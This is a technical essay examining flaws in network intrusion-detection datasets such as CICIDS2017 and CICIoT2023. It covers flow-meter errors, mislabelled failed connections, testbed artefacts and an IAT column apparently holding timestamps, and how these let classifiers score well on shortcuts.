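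Merging separate connections into one flow could produce such counts. A meter that ignores flags groups all packets with the same addresses, ports and protocol, as long as no gap exceeds 60 seconds and the whole flow lasts less than 120 seconds. If an attacking machine uses one port for three connections within that time and each ends in a reset, the meter records one row with three resets. A large flood has to reuse ports because there are only 65,535 port numbers. The Hulk attack has about 158,000 flows, so if they all ran from one address to one web port, each source port served at least 2.4 connections on average. Pekar and Jozsa found repeated flows with identical addresses and ports, which fits their suspicion about the gaps of just under 60 seconds.

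Yet merging probably accounts for few of the 38,559 flows. The repaired CICFlowMeter separates successive connections by starting a new row when a SYN follows a reset, and it still produced 38,267 attack flows with more than two resets. Most of the extra resets must therefore have occurred within single connections, where each packet that arrives after the first reset can trigger another. Overloaded servers, which Pekar and Jozsa suspect, would send such resets. The attacking machine would also send them if its tool closed the connection without reading the page, one for each remaining packet of the page. The reset column combines both directions, so it doesn't show which machine sent them.

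Whatever the cause, the pattern holds only on Wednesday. A rule that raises an alarm at the third reset is reliable that day, but on the other four days of Engelen and colleagues' release, only 22 of its 18,766 alarms would be correct. Friday's traffic includes about 95,000 DDoS flows, yet only nine attack flows that day have more than two resets. If overload alone produced such flows, one would expect more of them during a DDoS attack.

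### Duplicated and misordered packets

Even a flow meter that follows the right rules can distort features if the capture is faulty. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (Lanvin et al., 2022) reports that the captures contained some packets twice and others in the wrong order. Pekar and Jozsa followed the paper's cleaning procedure and removed 2.57 million duplicates from 56.4 million packets, or 4.6%. About 30,000 of the remaining packets, fewer than one in a thousand, were out of order.

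Duplicates can arise when a recording device captures a packet both entering and leaving a switch. If that happened to every packet in the page visit traced above, the duration would hardly change, but the flow would have 14 packets instead of 7. The mean IAT would fall from 0.75 to 0.35 seconds, the smallest gap would fall to almost zero and the reset count would double.

Comparing the two corrected releases indicates how much of the flag problem the duplicates explain, since Lanvin and colleagues dealt with them and Engelen and colleagues did not. Over the week, flows with more than two FINs fell from 51,541 to 39,285, or about a quarter, while flows with more than two resets fell by only 2%. Duplicates are therefore a likely source of many surplus FINs, but not of the surplus resets.

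Misordered packets are rarer, but a meter that reads them in file order subtracts a later time from an earlier one and gets a negative gap. In Engelen and colleagues' release, Pekar and Jozsa found 2,922 rows with negative values, many of them in the column for the smallest IAT. Lanvin and colleagues' release has no negative values, though Pekar and Jozsa could not tell whether better measurement or a later clean-up had removed them. A misplaced first packet can also swap a flow's forward and backward directions.

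CSE-CIC-IDS2018 duplicates traffic on a larger scale, because one capture file in the folder for 2 March 2018 contains the previous day's traffic. Anyone who processes the whole folder gets those flows twice. *CNS2022 Code*, by Liu, Engelen and colleagues, tells users to delete that file and sort the packets before computing flows.

### Recomputing the flows with another tool

If the flow meter matters this much, replacing it should change a dataset considerably. In *Revisiting Network Traffic Analysis*, Vitorino, Pinto and colleagues (2025) tested this on three datasets of smart-device traffic. They ran the captures through HERA, a tool built on the long-established flow meter Argus, with a 60-second interval, then trained random forests on the original and the new flow records.

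| Dataset | How the original grouped packets | Original rows (millions) | HERA rows (millions) | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, HERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-IoT | Argus, 5-second interval | 12.4 | 14.2 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| IoT-23 | Zeek, another flow meter | 31.4 | 6.3 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| CICIoT2023 | Fixed windows of 10 or 100 packets | 12.1 | 72.8 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

(The row counts cover the classes that Vitorino and colleagues used, and the CICIoT2023 figure is well below the dataset's full size.)

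For IoT-23, the number of rows fell by four fifths even though the captures were exactly the same. In CICIoT2023, the balance between classes changed as well. One of the Mirai floods grew from 135,890 rows to 5.2 million, while the distributed UDP flood shrank from 880,769 to 158,087. Classifiers trained on the two versions are therefore trained on very different mixtures of attacks.

Vitorino and colleagues conclude that recomputing flows gives more relevant features and better models. The row counts support them on how much the choice of tool matters. The scores are weaker evidence, because the flow meter was not the only thing that changed. The HERA version of CICIoT2023 includes source and destination ports, which the original features lacked, and leaves out the original's IAT column. Accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, and the ports alone might account for much of that. For IoT-23, Vitorino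 and colleagues labelled the new flows by looking up combinations of address, port and protocol, and then kept the ports as features. A forest could recover part of the labelling rule from them. (The original IoT-23 rows also had many missing values, so some of the gain is probably genuine.)

Bot-IoT's benign class rose from 7,441 rows to 1.6 million, which accounts for most of the dataset's growth. Pinto and colleagues explain that HERA marks a flow as benign whenever it finds no match in the list of known attacks. Some of those 1.6 million rows may therefore be attack traffic that failed to match.

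### Why the scores barely moved

Better flow records made little difference to accuracy on CICIDS2017. Pekar and Jozsa trained a random forest to tell attack traffic from benign traffic, using each of their five versions of the dataset and treating each day with attacks separately. Accuracy was never below 0.983. FIN and reset counts were seldom among the most important features, except on Friday.

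On the original Tuesday data, which contains the FTP and SSH password attacks, the forest found only 77% of the attack rows despite an accuracy of 0.993. On each of the other four versions, it found more than 99.8%. Engelen and colleagues' forest did not have this problem with the original rows, possibly because it used different features. Pekar and Jozsa used only columns that both flow meters provide, which excluded three of the four features that the other forest had used to tell one attack's appendices from another's. About half of Tuesday's attack rows were appendices, and without those features, many of them probably looked just like the end of a benign connection.

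Simpler models were also more sensitive to the appendices. Rosay and colleagues wrote their own flow meter, which discards the packets left over after a connection closes, and compared seven algorithms on the old and new rows. The random forest's accuracy rose from 99.90% to 99.96%. Linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with straight boundaries, improved from 88.1% to 96.6%, and its false alarms fell from 22% of benign rows to 6%. A forest can separate the appendices into their own region, whereas a linear model must fit them and the complete flows with the same boundary.

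A forest's score is therefore stable partly because the model is flexible and partly because of how researchers test it. For each of the five versions, Pekar and Jozsa used the same meter for the training and test rows, so the forest could learn a consistent error, just as it can learn any artefact under a random split. The error would hurt detection only if a different meter computed the rows on the network that the detector is supposed to protect.

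A classifier can score highly even when the recording software causes many flows to be mislabelled. One NFStream version closes flows at the first flag, so leftover packets again become separate rows. On Monday, when there were no attacks, it produced 49% more benign rows than the version that ignores flags. On Wednesday it produced 110% more, while the number of attack rows hardly changed. The increase beyond Monday's rate is about 200,000 rows, or roughly one for each attack connection. Many of these rows are probably the ends of attacks, labelled benign because they carry no data. The forest's accuracy on Wednesday was still 0.9998.

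In their other study, Pekar and Jozsa trained a random forest on complete flows from Wednesday and then tested it on flows that stopped early, like those a real-time detector would have to classify. Precision and recall fell by up to 30%, and the forest needed at least seven packets per flow to remain reliable. When they cut the training flows in the same way, performance mostly held up. The attacks and the captured packets were the same throughout, so the loss came from training and testing on flows that ended at different points.

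Duplicate rows can also raise a classifier's test score. Short flows can differ in only a few ways, so some produce identical rows, and a random split may put copies in both the training and test sets. The corrected releases have not removed this problem. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses an improved version of CICIDS2017 that Liu and colleagues built on the earlier repairs, and still discards 384,774 of 2,099,971 flows, or 18%. Some were exact copies of other rows. The rest had features that appeared under more than one label, so no classifier could label them all correctly.

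## How can staging and labelling attacks create false clues?

Even a perfect flow meter records only what happened on the testbed, and the testbed's builders decided most of that. Researchers learned how much those decisions matter from a dataset made in 1999, long before CICFlowMeter existed.

### The 1999 DARPA data

With funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated a network modelled on an Air Force base and recorded five weeks of traffic. Two of the first three weeks had no attacks. The last two weeks contained 201 attacks, which were used to test 18 detection systems from eight organisations. The best four systems detected 40–55% of the attacks they were designed for, with no more than 100 false alarms.

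*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) tested the dataset with a detector that "could not possibly work". The detector read one byte of each incoming SYN packet, recorded the values that occurred in an attack-free week, and then raised an alarm at any new value. When it read the third byte of the source address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms, which would have made it competitive with the top systems.

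One of the bytes Mahoney and Chan tried was the time-to-live (TTL), a counter that the sender sets and each router lowers by one so that stray packets eventually expire. Its value on arrival depends on the sender's operating system and the number of routers on the way. In the DARPA data, many hostile packets had a TTL one lower than that of the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the Laboratory generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even when both used the same IP address.

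They then mixed in real traffic from a university department's server and ran the detector again.

| Byte examined | Attacks found / false alarms, simulated traffic | Attacks found / false alarms, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Source address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

The simulated background had been too tidy. It contained 9 of the 256 possible TTL values, against 177 in the real traffic, and 29 outside client addresses, against 24,924. Almost anything an attacker's machine did differently stood out. Mixing changed only the benign side, since the attack packets stayed exactly as they were, so the lost detections must have depended on that narrow background. (The real traffic came from one server and was not entirely clean. Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests in it.)

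The TTL clue also appears in UNSW-NB15, a widely used dataset from 2015. In *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, Flood (2025) found that TTL and protocol alone separate the dataset's attacks from its benign traffic with 98% accuracy. The machines under attack ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines receiving benign traffic, so their TTL values differed.

### What a testbed holds constant

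The same staging decisions affect both TTL and timing. TTL is easy to delete from a table, but timing is harder to deal with because researchers have good reasons to keep it.

The choice of attacking machine can create false clues. Four machines produced the attacks in CICIDS2017, one running Kali Linux and three running Windows 8.1, according to *NetSentry* (2022). The operating system's retry timer sets the gaps between retries in failed connections, and the system also influences the initial window size. Flood trained a random forest on initial window size alone, and it identified DoS Hulk almost perfectly in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but a forest trained in the same way identified none of the Hulk flows in CICIDS2017.

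Attack tool settings can also create false clues. Engelen and colleagues could not establish whether the makers of CICIDS2017 varied these settings. The targets varied little, as Flood found that all the denial-of-service attacks requested the same page, the Apache web server's default. Excluding flow-meter errors, the server sent within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of cases, and no benign flow had that size. With the usual maximum of 1,460 bytes of data per packet, such a reply takes eight packets. Eight packets from the same server over the same path take roughly the same time, so the duration and mean IAT of a completed request should vary little too. An attacker who requested a larger page would change all of these numbers without changing the attack.

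Network delay matters most for flows with few packets. In a probe of a closed port, for example, the only gap between packets is the target's reply time. If every probe crosses the same laboratory link, a scan of 159,000 ports yields 159,000 measurements of that link. Suppose the round trip takes 1 millisecond on the testbed and 80 milliseconds for a scanner in another country. The rule "one reset and a duration below 5 milliseconds" would detect every scan on the testbed but none from the other country. Engelen and colleagues describe how the attackers in CICIDS2017 reached their victims over the internet from a separate network. The simulated users worked inside the victims' network, so the delay on the attackers' route may be enough to distinguish attacks from normal traffic.

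Some testbed networks instead perform unrealistically badly. Flood measured TCP retransmission rates above 34% in Bot-IoT and 15% in CICIDS2017, when the rate is usually no more than about 3%. Each real retransmission adds a delay, so two runs of the same attack can produce flows with quite different gaps between packets, which makes the attack class look more varied than it is. Part of the CICIDS2017 figure may come from duplicated packets in its captures, which are easily mistaken for retransmissions.

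The attacks in CICIDS2017 do not overlap in time, according to the timetable in *An incremental hybrid adaptive network-based IDS in Software Defined Networks* (2024). On the Wednesday, Slowhttptest ran from 10:14 to 10:35, Hulk from 10:43 to 11:00 and GoldenEye from 11:10 to 11:23. On the Friday, the botnet ran for an hour from 10:02, and the port scans began at 13:55. The attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are even further apart. *XION* (2026), which uses that dataset to test a method for explaining anomalies, notes that each attack has its own calendar day.

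Deleting the timestamp stops a classifier from using the time of day directly, and Flood found one published detector whose results depended heavily on that column. But the remaining timing columns can still reflect when the traffic was recorded. The GoldenEye attack ran for 13 minutes, starting ten minutes after the Hulk attack on the web server ended. If the server was still slow or the link was busy, every GoldenEye row shares that condition, and a random split puts rows from the same 13 minutes in both the training and test sets. A survey by El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, lists the artificial separation of benign and malicious traffic in time among the known faults of both datasets.

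### Labels from an address and a clock

The labels in CICIDS2017 also came from the attack schedule and the machines' addresses. The published attack times were imprecise, so Engelen and colleagues had to adjust them before they could reproduce the labels. *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2023) calls labelling by time and address dangerous because any harmless traffic between the attacking and target machines during a scheduled attack is labelled as part of it.

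In TON_IoT, a 2019 dataset of smart-device traffic, Flood found that DNS lookups unrelated to any attack make up 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class and 28% of those in the class for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in web pages. A typical lookup is one question and one answer over UDP, so it has a single short gap between packets and no resets. A classifier trained on these rows could learn to associate denial of service with brief exchanges without resets, and it would score well on the test set because the same lookups appear there.

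The rule has a second weakness, which affects resets more directly. It labels connections in which the attacker tried to do something and failed.

### The botnet's refused connections

The best-documented case is the botnet in CICIDS2017, whose controller refused about two-thirds of connection attempts. The refused attempts carried no commands or stolen data, but they were labelled "Bot" because they came from infected machines during the hour of the attack.

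Engelen and colleagues built three versions of the dataset. The original version reproduces the published rows as closely as possible. The intermediate version uses a corrected flow meter. The final version adds a payload filter, which relabels an attack flow as an "attempted" attack if the side that opened the connection sent no data. The filter covers every attack class except port scans, which need no data to succeed. They trained and tested a random forest on each version.

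| Version | Botnet rows | Precision | Recall | F1 | Slowhttptest rows | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,956 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 5,499 | 0.98 |
| Flow meter corrected | 2,208 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 5,109 | 0.98 |
| Payload filter added | 738 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1,742 | 0.99 |

The filter removed 1,470 of the 2,208 botnet rows (67%), which matches the share of refused calls. The forest's reliance on resets in the original rows therefore meant that it had learned to detect failed connections instead of botnet traffic, as Engelen and colleagues conclude.

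It was a poor shortcut, since the forest missed more than half of the class. The weighted average F1 did not reveal this, because it was 0.99 in all three versions. The scores also do not show how many refused calls the forest recognised. At the intermediate stage, a recall of 0.40 corresponds to about 880 of the 2,208 rows. The forest found only a tenth of the refused calls if those rows included all 738 calls that carried data, and 60% if they included none, so it missed at least 40% of the refused calls.

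The likely reason is that a refused connection and a probe of a closed port both appear as a SYN followed by a reset. The same dataset has about 159,000 port-scan rows, most of them probably of this form, plus any refused connections in benign traffic. A reset narrows the possibilities to refused connections but gives little indication of who made them. Engelen and colleagues likewise describe the botnet's failed connections as a source of confusion for the random forest.

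### Did the repair create a new clue?

After the filter, the absence of resets became an important sign of botnet traffic, probably because the refused connection attempts and their resets now counted as benign.

The class sizes support this explanation. Adding up the rows each attack class lost to the filter gives 9,103 attempted flows. (The paper's table lists 447,362, but that is exactly the number of rows the benign class lost in the earlier step, so it appears to be a mistake.) With the attempted flows added, the benign class has about 1.83 million rows. Even if only half of them lacked a reset, a row without one would still be over 1,200 times as likely to be benign as botnet, so "no reset" is close to useless as a clue across the whole dataset.

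The reset column becomes useful once other features have picked out the connections that look like calls to the controller. Among these, it separates 738 successful calls from 1,470 refused ones. If the forest used it this way, the relabelled rows made the absence of resets informative, and a botnet detector elsewhere would gain little from it.

This could be tested by deleting the attempted flows from both the training and test sets and training again. If F1 stayed near 0.99 and the reset column lost its importance, the relabelling had created the clue. If the column stayed important, the botnet's successful connections would differ from benign traffic in how they end, perhaps because the bot program closes its connections cleanly while some simulated users' programs abort theirs. That would be a real difference in the captures, although it could still be peculiar to this program and these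 users. A fall in F1 would suggest that the forest's performance had depended on the refused connections as a contrast. Engelen and colleagues reported no such test.

The jump from 0.53 to 0.99 also overstates the improvement, because after filtering, the forest no longer has to detect the refused calls, which were the hard cases. The test set now has only about 185 botnet rows, all from one botnet program in one hour.

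It is debatable whether a refused call should count as benign, because to someone defending a network, a PC that keeps calling a dead controller is infected. Engelen and colleagues reply that a detector which judges each flow in isolation cannot determine whether a failed connection belongs to a larger campaign, and for such a detector that seems right. But the exemption for port scans makes the labels awkward, because a refused connection now counts as an attack if a scanner made it and as benign if an infected PC did. Each flow has only two packets, so the classifier must tell them apart by the headers, the port and the reply time, and the reply time depends mostly on the packets' route.

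### Slowhttptest after the same filter

The payload filter removed almost the same share of Slowhttptest rows (3,367 of 5,109, or 66%). F1 for this attack hardly changed, but the forest came to rely on inter-arrival time (IAT).

The same objection applies here, because the benign class again includes the empty connections. Some of these probably also contain long gaps, caused by repeated SYNs. Some of IAT's importance may come from differences between these long gaps and the others.

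Even before anyone looked at the data, the attack's method gave a reason to expect long gaps. By contrast, the only reason to expect a botnet's connections to end without resets is that a controller has to accept a connection to give orders. IAT is therefore the better candidate for an attack signature, but the gaps came from one 21-minute run against one server, so they don't show that the forest learned a rule that would transfer. Dropping the attempted flows would be informative here too, because IAT should keep its importance if the gaps are a signature.

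If the empty connections appeared because the server had gone down, they also depend on the server that was attacked. Catillo and colleagues cite evidence that the denial-of-service attacks in CICIDS2017 are mostly ineffective against a well-configured server, so two thirds of this class might never have appeared if the attacks had targeted one.

### Attacks that never connected in CSE-CIC-IDS2018

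CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is larger than CICIDS2017 but contains the same kinds of mistake. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found previously undocumented errors in how the makers of both datasets ran the attacks, computed the features, documented the work and assigned the labels. They say the errors cast doubt on the findings of numerous publications. The makers had never released their labelling rules, so Liu and colleagues reconstructed them from the data, corrected them and published the result. Their code includes two scripts that measure the effect of the labelling errors alone.

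Two classes in this dataset have a more serious problem than the botnet's refused connections. According to *NetSentry*, the traffic labelled as FTP password guessing and as Slowhttptest consists only of SYN and RST packets. Flood confirms that the FTP attack targeted a closed port. The FTP class therefore contains no passwords, and the Slowhttptest class contains neither HTTP traffic nor slow connections. If each attempt became its own flow, a row in either class has one short gap between packets and one reset, like a probe of a closed port.

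A classifier can learn these classes easily, but it will learn resets and short gaps as signs of attacks that require neither. This also affects tests across datasets. Slowhttptest has long gaps in the repaired CICIDS2017, but a class of the same name in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has one short gap. A model that had learned the attack's real behaviour from the first dataset would fail on the second, and that failure would not be evidence that it had learned the wrong behaviour.

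*NetSentry* deleted both classes and added 4,050 flows of its own recordings of FTP password guessing. These flows contain actual guesses, but they come from another network with its own delays, so a classifier could now use timing to identify the class by where it was recorded.

### Flood's six design flaws

Flood looked for such problems systematically in seven datasets with more than 65 attack classes. In the manual part, Flood grouped flows by destination port and by the bytes sent in each direction, traced an example from each group back to its packets, and checked it for six flaws. All seven datasets had questionable features. Flood calls the flaws "bad design smells", warning signs that need not invalidate a result.

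An automatic score then estimated how common five of the flaws are in each class. The table counts the high-scoring classes in CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with a cut-off of 0.95 for the first three flaws and 0.10 for the two that concern labels. Flood used judgement to decide which cases to highlight as severe, so other cut-offs would be defensible.

| Flaw | What the score measures | Classes with high scores | Bearing on timing and resets |
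|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | Average similarity of flows within a cluster | 17 of 26 | Fixed tools and targets repeat the same gaps and durations |
| Traffic collapse | Share of near-identical pairs in the most uniform cluster | 15 of 26 | A closed port reduces an attack to a SYN and a reset |
| Highly dependent features | Best F1 that a forest reaches with one feature | 19 of 26 | The one feature may be a timing or reset column |
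| Wrong labels | Share of rows whose nearest neighbours mostly have another label | 9 of 28 | Failed connections count as attacks |
| Unclear ground truth | Share of rows sent to ports used by background services | 1 of 28 | Lookups add short flows without resets |
| Artificial diversity | Retransmission rate of the whole capture | No score per class | Retransmissions add gaps unrelated to the attack |

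Flood also ran four of the measures on a collection of mostly real datasets from other fields, such as medicine and handwriting recognition. The measures flagged problems in the intrusion-detection classes about three times as often as in this collection.

High similarity is sometimes a real property of the attack. The port scan in CICIDS2017 scores 0.99 for both poor diversity and collapse, as would any scan of closed ports, because the attack is so repetitive. FTP password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has almost the same scores, 0.99 and 1.00, but the reason is that the attack failed. Distinguishing the two cases required inspecting the packets, because the scores alone were not enough. The single-feature scores are similarly limited. They show that one column was enough to separate a class from benign traffic, but not that the column was IAT, duration or the reset count.

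The score for wrong labels is the least reliable for the cases described here. It did detect the confusion between the two failed attacks of 2018, since 56% of the Slowhttptest rows had neighbours from another class, mostly FTP guessing. But the botnet class in CICIDS2017 scores only 0.01, although two thirds of its connections were refused, and FTP guessing in 2018 scores zero. The score is based on rows whose labels differ from those of their neighbours. When a labelling rule makes the same mistake hundreds of times, the mislabelled rows are one another's neighbours and share a label, so the score stays low.

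## What does inter-arrival time measure in CICIoT2023?

A classifier can also rely on a column that doesn't contain what its name suggests. Three columns in the original CICIoT2023 files seem to have this problem: IAT, Duration and rst_count. Researchers have read all three as signs of attack behaviour.

### A model that ranks IAT first

In *Explainable Threat Attribution for IoT Networks Using Conditional SHAP and Flow Behavior*, Ozechi and Okonkwoabutu (2026) used about a million rows from CICIoT2023, sorted into benign traffic and seven attack families. They compared five kinds of tree ensemble and chose gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. They gave rare classes extra weight in training. On 297,816 held-out rows, the model reached a macro-F1 of 0.86. It classified DDoS, DoS and Mirai traffic almost perfectly, but its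 F1 was only 0.67 for password guessing and 0.61 for web attacks.

Ozechi and Okonkwoabutu used SHAP, which divides a model's output among its features, to see which features the model relied on. Inter-arrival time (IAT) ranked first. Low IAT pushed predictions towards DoS and DDoS. They interpret low values as a sign of bursty traffic, since flooding tools send packets in rapid succession. They interpret resets as a sign of disrupted sessions. High reset counts pushed predictions towards benign traffic, which they attribute to normal session closures, and had mixed effects on spoofing, which they link to failed handshakes.

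This reasoning is sensible if the columns measure what their names suggest. Floods do shorten the gaps between packets, and resets are common in ordinary traffic. Ozechi and Okonkwoabutu also say that the model may depend on narrow IAT thresholds, so a slightly slower flood could escape detection. They add that the dataset is static and that computing many of the features requires data from a large part of a session.

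But in their results, high IAT values pushed predictions towards Mirai, and they suggest that these flows are quiet exchanges with a controller. This is odd because all three Mirai classes in CICIoT2023 are floods. If the IAT column measured real gaps between packets, Mirai flows should have values similar to those of the other floods.

### How the packets became rows

Neto and colleagues split 548 GB of captures into 10 MB pieces and computed a set of features for every packet. They then averaged these features over windows of consecutive packets, and each window became one row. The windows contained 100 packets for DDoS, DoS and Mirai, and 10 packets for benign traffic and all other attacks. Neto and colleagues chose two sizes to reduce the imbalance between classes, but this made the number of packets averaged in each row depend on its label.

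Each attack in CICIoT2023 was run as a separate experiment, and all the traffic in that capture was labelled with the attack's name. Each class therefore has its own recording time. The timestamp was dropped before training because it does not describe how the network behaves.

### Gaps of 83 seconds

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC IoT dataset 2023* page lists the quartiles of inter-arrival time (IAT) as 83,071,566, 83,124,522 and 83,343,908, and the maximum as 167,639,436. Ozechi and Okonkwoabutu treated the values as microseconds, which makes the median gap 83 seconds. At that pace, a window of 100 packets would last 2.3 hours, and the 44.7 million flood rows, each covering one such window, would span nearly 12,000 years if placed end to end.

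The packet-rate column has a median of 15.8 packets a second, which implies gaps of about 0.06 seconds. Reading IAT as nanoseconds would bring its median close to that, but it wouldn't explain why the IAT values vary so little. Real gaps should vary about as much as the packet rates do, yet the middle half of the IAT values lies within a range of 0.33%, while the middle half of the packet rates runs from 2.1 to 117 a second.

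The values make more sense as dates. Computers commonly store time as Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Multiplying the quartiles by 20 and the maximum by 10 gives plausible Unix times.

| Statistic | IAT | Multiplied by | Result | Date as Unix time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 83,071,566 | 20 | 1,661,431,320 | 25 August 2022 |
| Median | 83,124,522.4 | 20 | 1,662,490,448 | 6 September 2022 |
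| 75th percentile | 83,343,908 | 20 | 1,666,878,160 | 27 October 2022 |
| Maximum | 167,639,436 | 10 | 1,676,394,360 | 14 February 2023 |

Many numbers can be turned into dates by choosing the right multiplier, but two other columns provide independent evidence of a cycle of 20 packets.

### Evidence for a 20-packet cycle

The column called Number, which should give the number of packets in a flow, has the value 9.5 at all three quartiles. A counter that runs from 1 to 19 and returns to 0 on the twentieth packet has exactly this average:

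$$\frac{1+2+\dots+19+0}{20} = 9.5.$$

The Weight column is the product of the numbers of incoming and outgoing packets. Suppose the program uses the same counter for both, and Weight keeps its previous value on the twentieth packet. Its average over the cycle, and over the last ten packets alone, would be

$$\frac{1^2+\dots+19^2+19^2}{20} = 141.55, \qquad \frac{11^2+\dots+19^2+19^2}{10} = 244.6.$$

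The published quartiles of Weight are all 141.55, and its maximum is 244.6. Such exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The program would normally compute an IAT by subtracting the previous packet's time from the current one. If it also reset the "previous time" to zero once per cycle, one gap in every 20 would be the full Unix time $T$. A 100-packet window would contain five such values. With the true gaps written as $g_i$, its average would be

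$$\text{IAT} = \frac{5T + \sum g_i}{100} \approx \frac{T}{20},$$

because $T$ is about 1.66 billion seconds and the true gaps are tiny beside it. Windows of ten packets would alternate. One would contain the full timestamp and average about $T/10$, and the next would contain only true gaps and average close to zero.

This predicts the spread of the IAT values. About 4.2% of the rows come from the ten-packet classes. Half of those should lie near zero and half near 166 million, each roughly 83 million from the mean, while nearly all other rows should lie close to the mean. The standard deviation should therefore be about 83.2 million × √0.042, or 17.1 million, and the published figure is 17.0 million. The same calculation gives 0.82 for Number and 21.2 for Weight, against published values of 0.82 and 21.1.

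### How secure is the inference?

The dates fit the captures, since packets in the backdoor-malware capture have timestamps from 13 February 2023, one day before the date implied by the largest IAT. The paper by Neto and colleagues confirms the two window sizes but defines IAT as the time since the previous packet and doesn't mention a cycle.

*Research checkpoint #03*, a post by the student researcher otavioolsilva, describes the scripts that produced the table. The scripts read the packets in order of arrival, average them in windows and leave the timestamp out of the output. The post warns that timestamps could lead a model to classify traffic by time period instead of purpose, but it does not discuss how the scripts calculate IAT. If the IAT column works as the arithmetic suggests, dropping the timestamp did not remove that risk.

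Engelen and colleagues found a similar fault in CICFlowMeter, whose active and idle columns contained absolute timestamps, and Goldschmidt and Chudá report that wrong timestamps are common in intrusion datasets. No published audit seems to have examined this column in CICIoT2023, so the timestamp interpretation remains an inference, although the statistics support it strongly.

### What the model could have learned from it

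If the inference is right, IAT would give a classifier two clues to the label. The first is the window size. Flood rows would have IAT values near 83 million, while other rows would have values near zero or 166 million. This fits Ozechi and Okonkwoabutu's observation that DDoS, DoS and Mirai had compact, low IAT values and other classes had much higher ones.

The second clue is the recording time. In a flood row, an increase of 1 in IAT would correspond to 20 seconds of clock time, so the IAT values of two floods recorded an hour apart would differ by 180. A decision tree can split on this difference, and converting the column from "microseconds" to "seconds" wouldn't prevent it, because a tree uses only the order of the values. This could help explain how the model separates DoS from DDoS so well, even though many of these attacks used the same tool. It could also explain the odd result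 for Mirai, if those captures came later than most of the other floods.

The preprocessing may have made IAT more important. Ozechi and Okonkwoabutu found that IAT, Number and Weight overlapped heavily with other columns. A shared 20-packet cycle would explain at least some of the overlap. They removed Number and Weight but kept IAT, which left it as one of the few columns that indicated the window size.

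### Duration is time-to-live

The feature table in the dataset paper defines the Duration column as time-to-live (TTL). The column has a median of 64 and a maximum of 255, which are typical TTL values. A separate column, flow_duration, holds the length of the flow.

Ozechi and Okonkwoabutu list Duration among the timing features, but it holds TTL values. The correlation of 0.75 they found between Duration and rst_count is therefore between TTL and reset counts, though they suggest that it may reflect flows that were longer or ended prematurely.

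The attacking Raspberry Pis were on the same local network as their victims, so their packets would arrive with a TTL close to its starting value, normally 64. Replies from internet servers can start at 64, 128 or 255 and lose one at each router, so a high average TTL suggests communication with the internet, which is common in benign smart-home traffic. TTL would then reflect where the testbed's builders placed the attackers, as it did in the DARPA data.

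### A reset count that may not count resets

The rst_count column has a mean of 38.5, a 75th percentile of 0.01 and a maximum of 9,613. No window contains more than 100 packets, so the column can't count only the resets in one window. Neto and colleagues define it as the number of packets with the reset flag set in the same flow, which suggests a running total across windows.

Most of the large reset totals probably come from traffic other than the RST-FIN flood. The flood supplies 8.7% of the rows, and its packets should carry both flags, yet the mean of fin_count is only 0.10. The program therefore seems to count each flood packet as a separate flow with one FIN. If it counts resets the same way, the flood adds only about 0.09 to the mean reset count of 38.5.

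The ACK column has the opposite problem, with a maximum of only 7.7. In an ordinary TCP connection, every packet after the first SYN normally carries an ACK, so a long connection should contain thousands of ACKs and very few resets. The published statistics instead show many resets and few ACKs.

The program may have attached some names to the wrong counts, so that rst_count contains ACKs or another common flag. Rosay and colleagues found swapped flag counters in CICFlowMeter, though CICIoT2023 used different software. A swap would explain why high rst_count values pushed predictions towards benign traffic, since long ordinary connections accumulate ACKs, while a flood that starts a new flow with every packet does not. This inference is much weaker than the one about IAT, because the totals are suspicious but no exact calculation shows what they contain.

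### The revised files and a new clue

The table exists in more than one version. The Institute's page lists 46 features. *Intrusion Detection Framework for Internet of Things with Rule Induction for Model Explanation* describes files downloaded from the Institute in December 2024 with 45,019,234 rows and 39 features plus the label. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* also uses 39 features but reports 46.8 million rows.

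*CIC IoT 2023*, a copy that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, is a 39-feature version of the dataset. In this version, Duration has become Time_To_Live, and IAT now holds fractions of a second, close to one divided by the packet rate. In the sample rows on the page, the reset count never exceeds the window size. The Mirai rows in that sample have rates of about 1,200 to 13,700 packets a second, which confirms that they are not low-traffic exchanges with a controller.

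None of the roughly 20 benign rows contains a reset, while one row from an operating-system scan has nine resets in ten packets and one from a SYN flood has 32 in 100. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that many resets indicate benign traffic.

Even the corrected IAT measures how busy the monitored link was, not the gaps within a single connection. Many sample rows mix TCP, UDP and other protocols, so a window must contain packets from several conversations. This makes the column useful for detecting floods, but it hides the pauses in a slow attack. In the sample's one Slowloris row, the mean gap is about a millisecond, because packets from the attacker's many open connections alternate with one another and with other traffic.

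The revised files also make the window size more obvious, because Number is now either 10 or 100. The makers of the dataset used 100-packet windows only for attacks, so a rule that raises an alarm whenever Number is 100 would produce no false alarms. Based on the family counts in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, it would find 97.3% of all attack rows without any information about the traffic.

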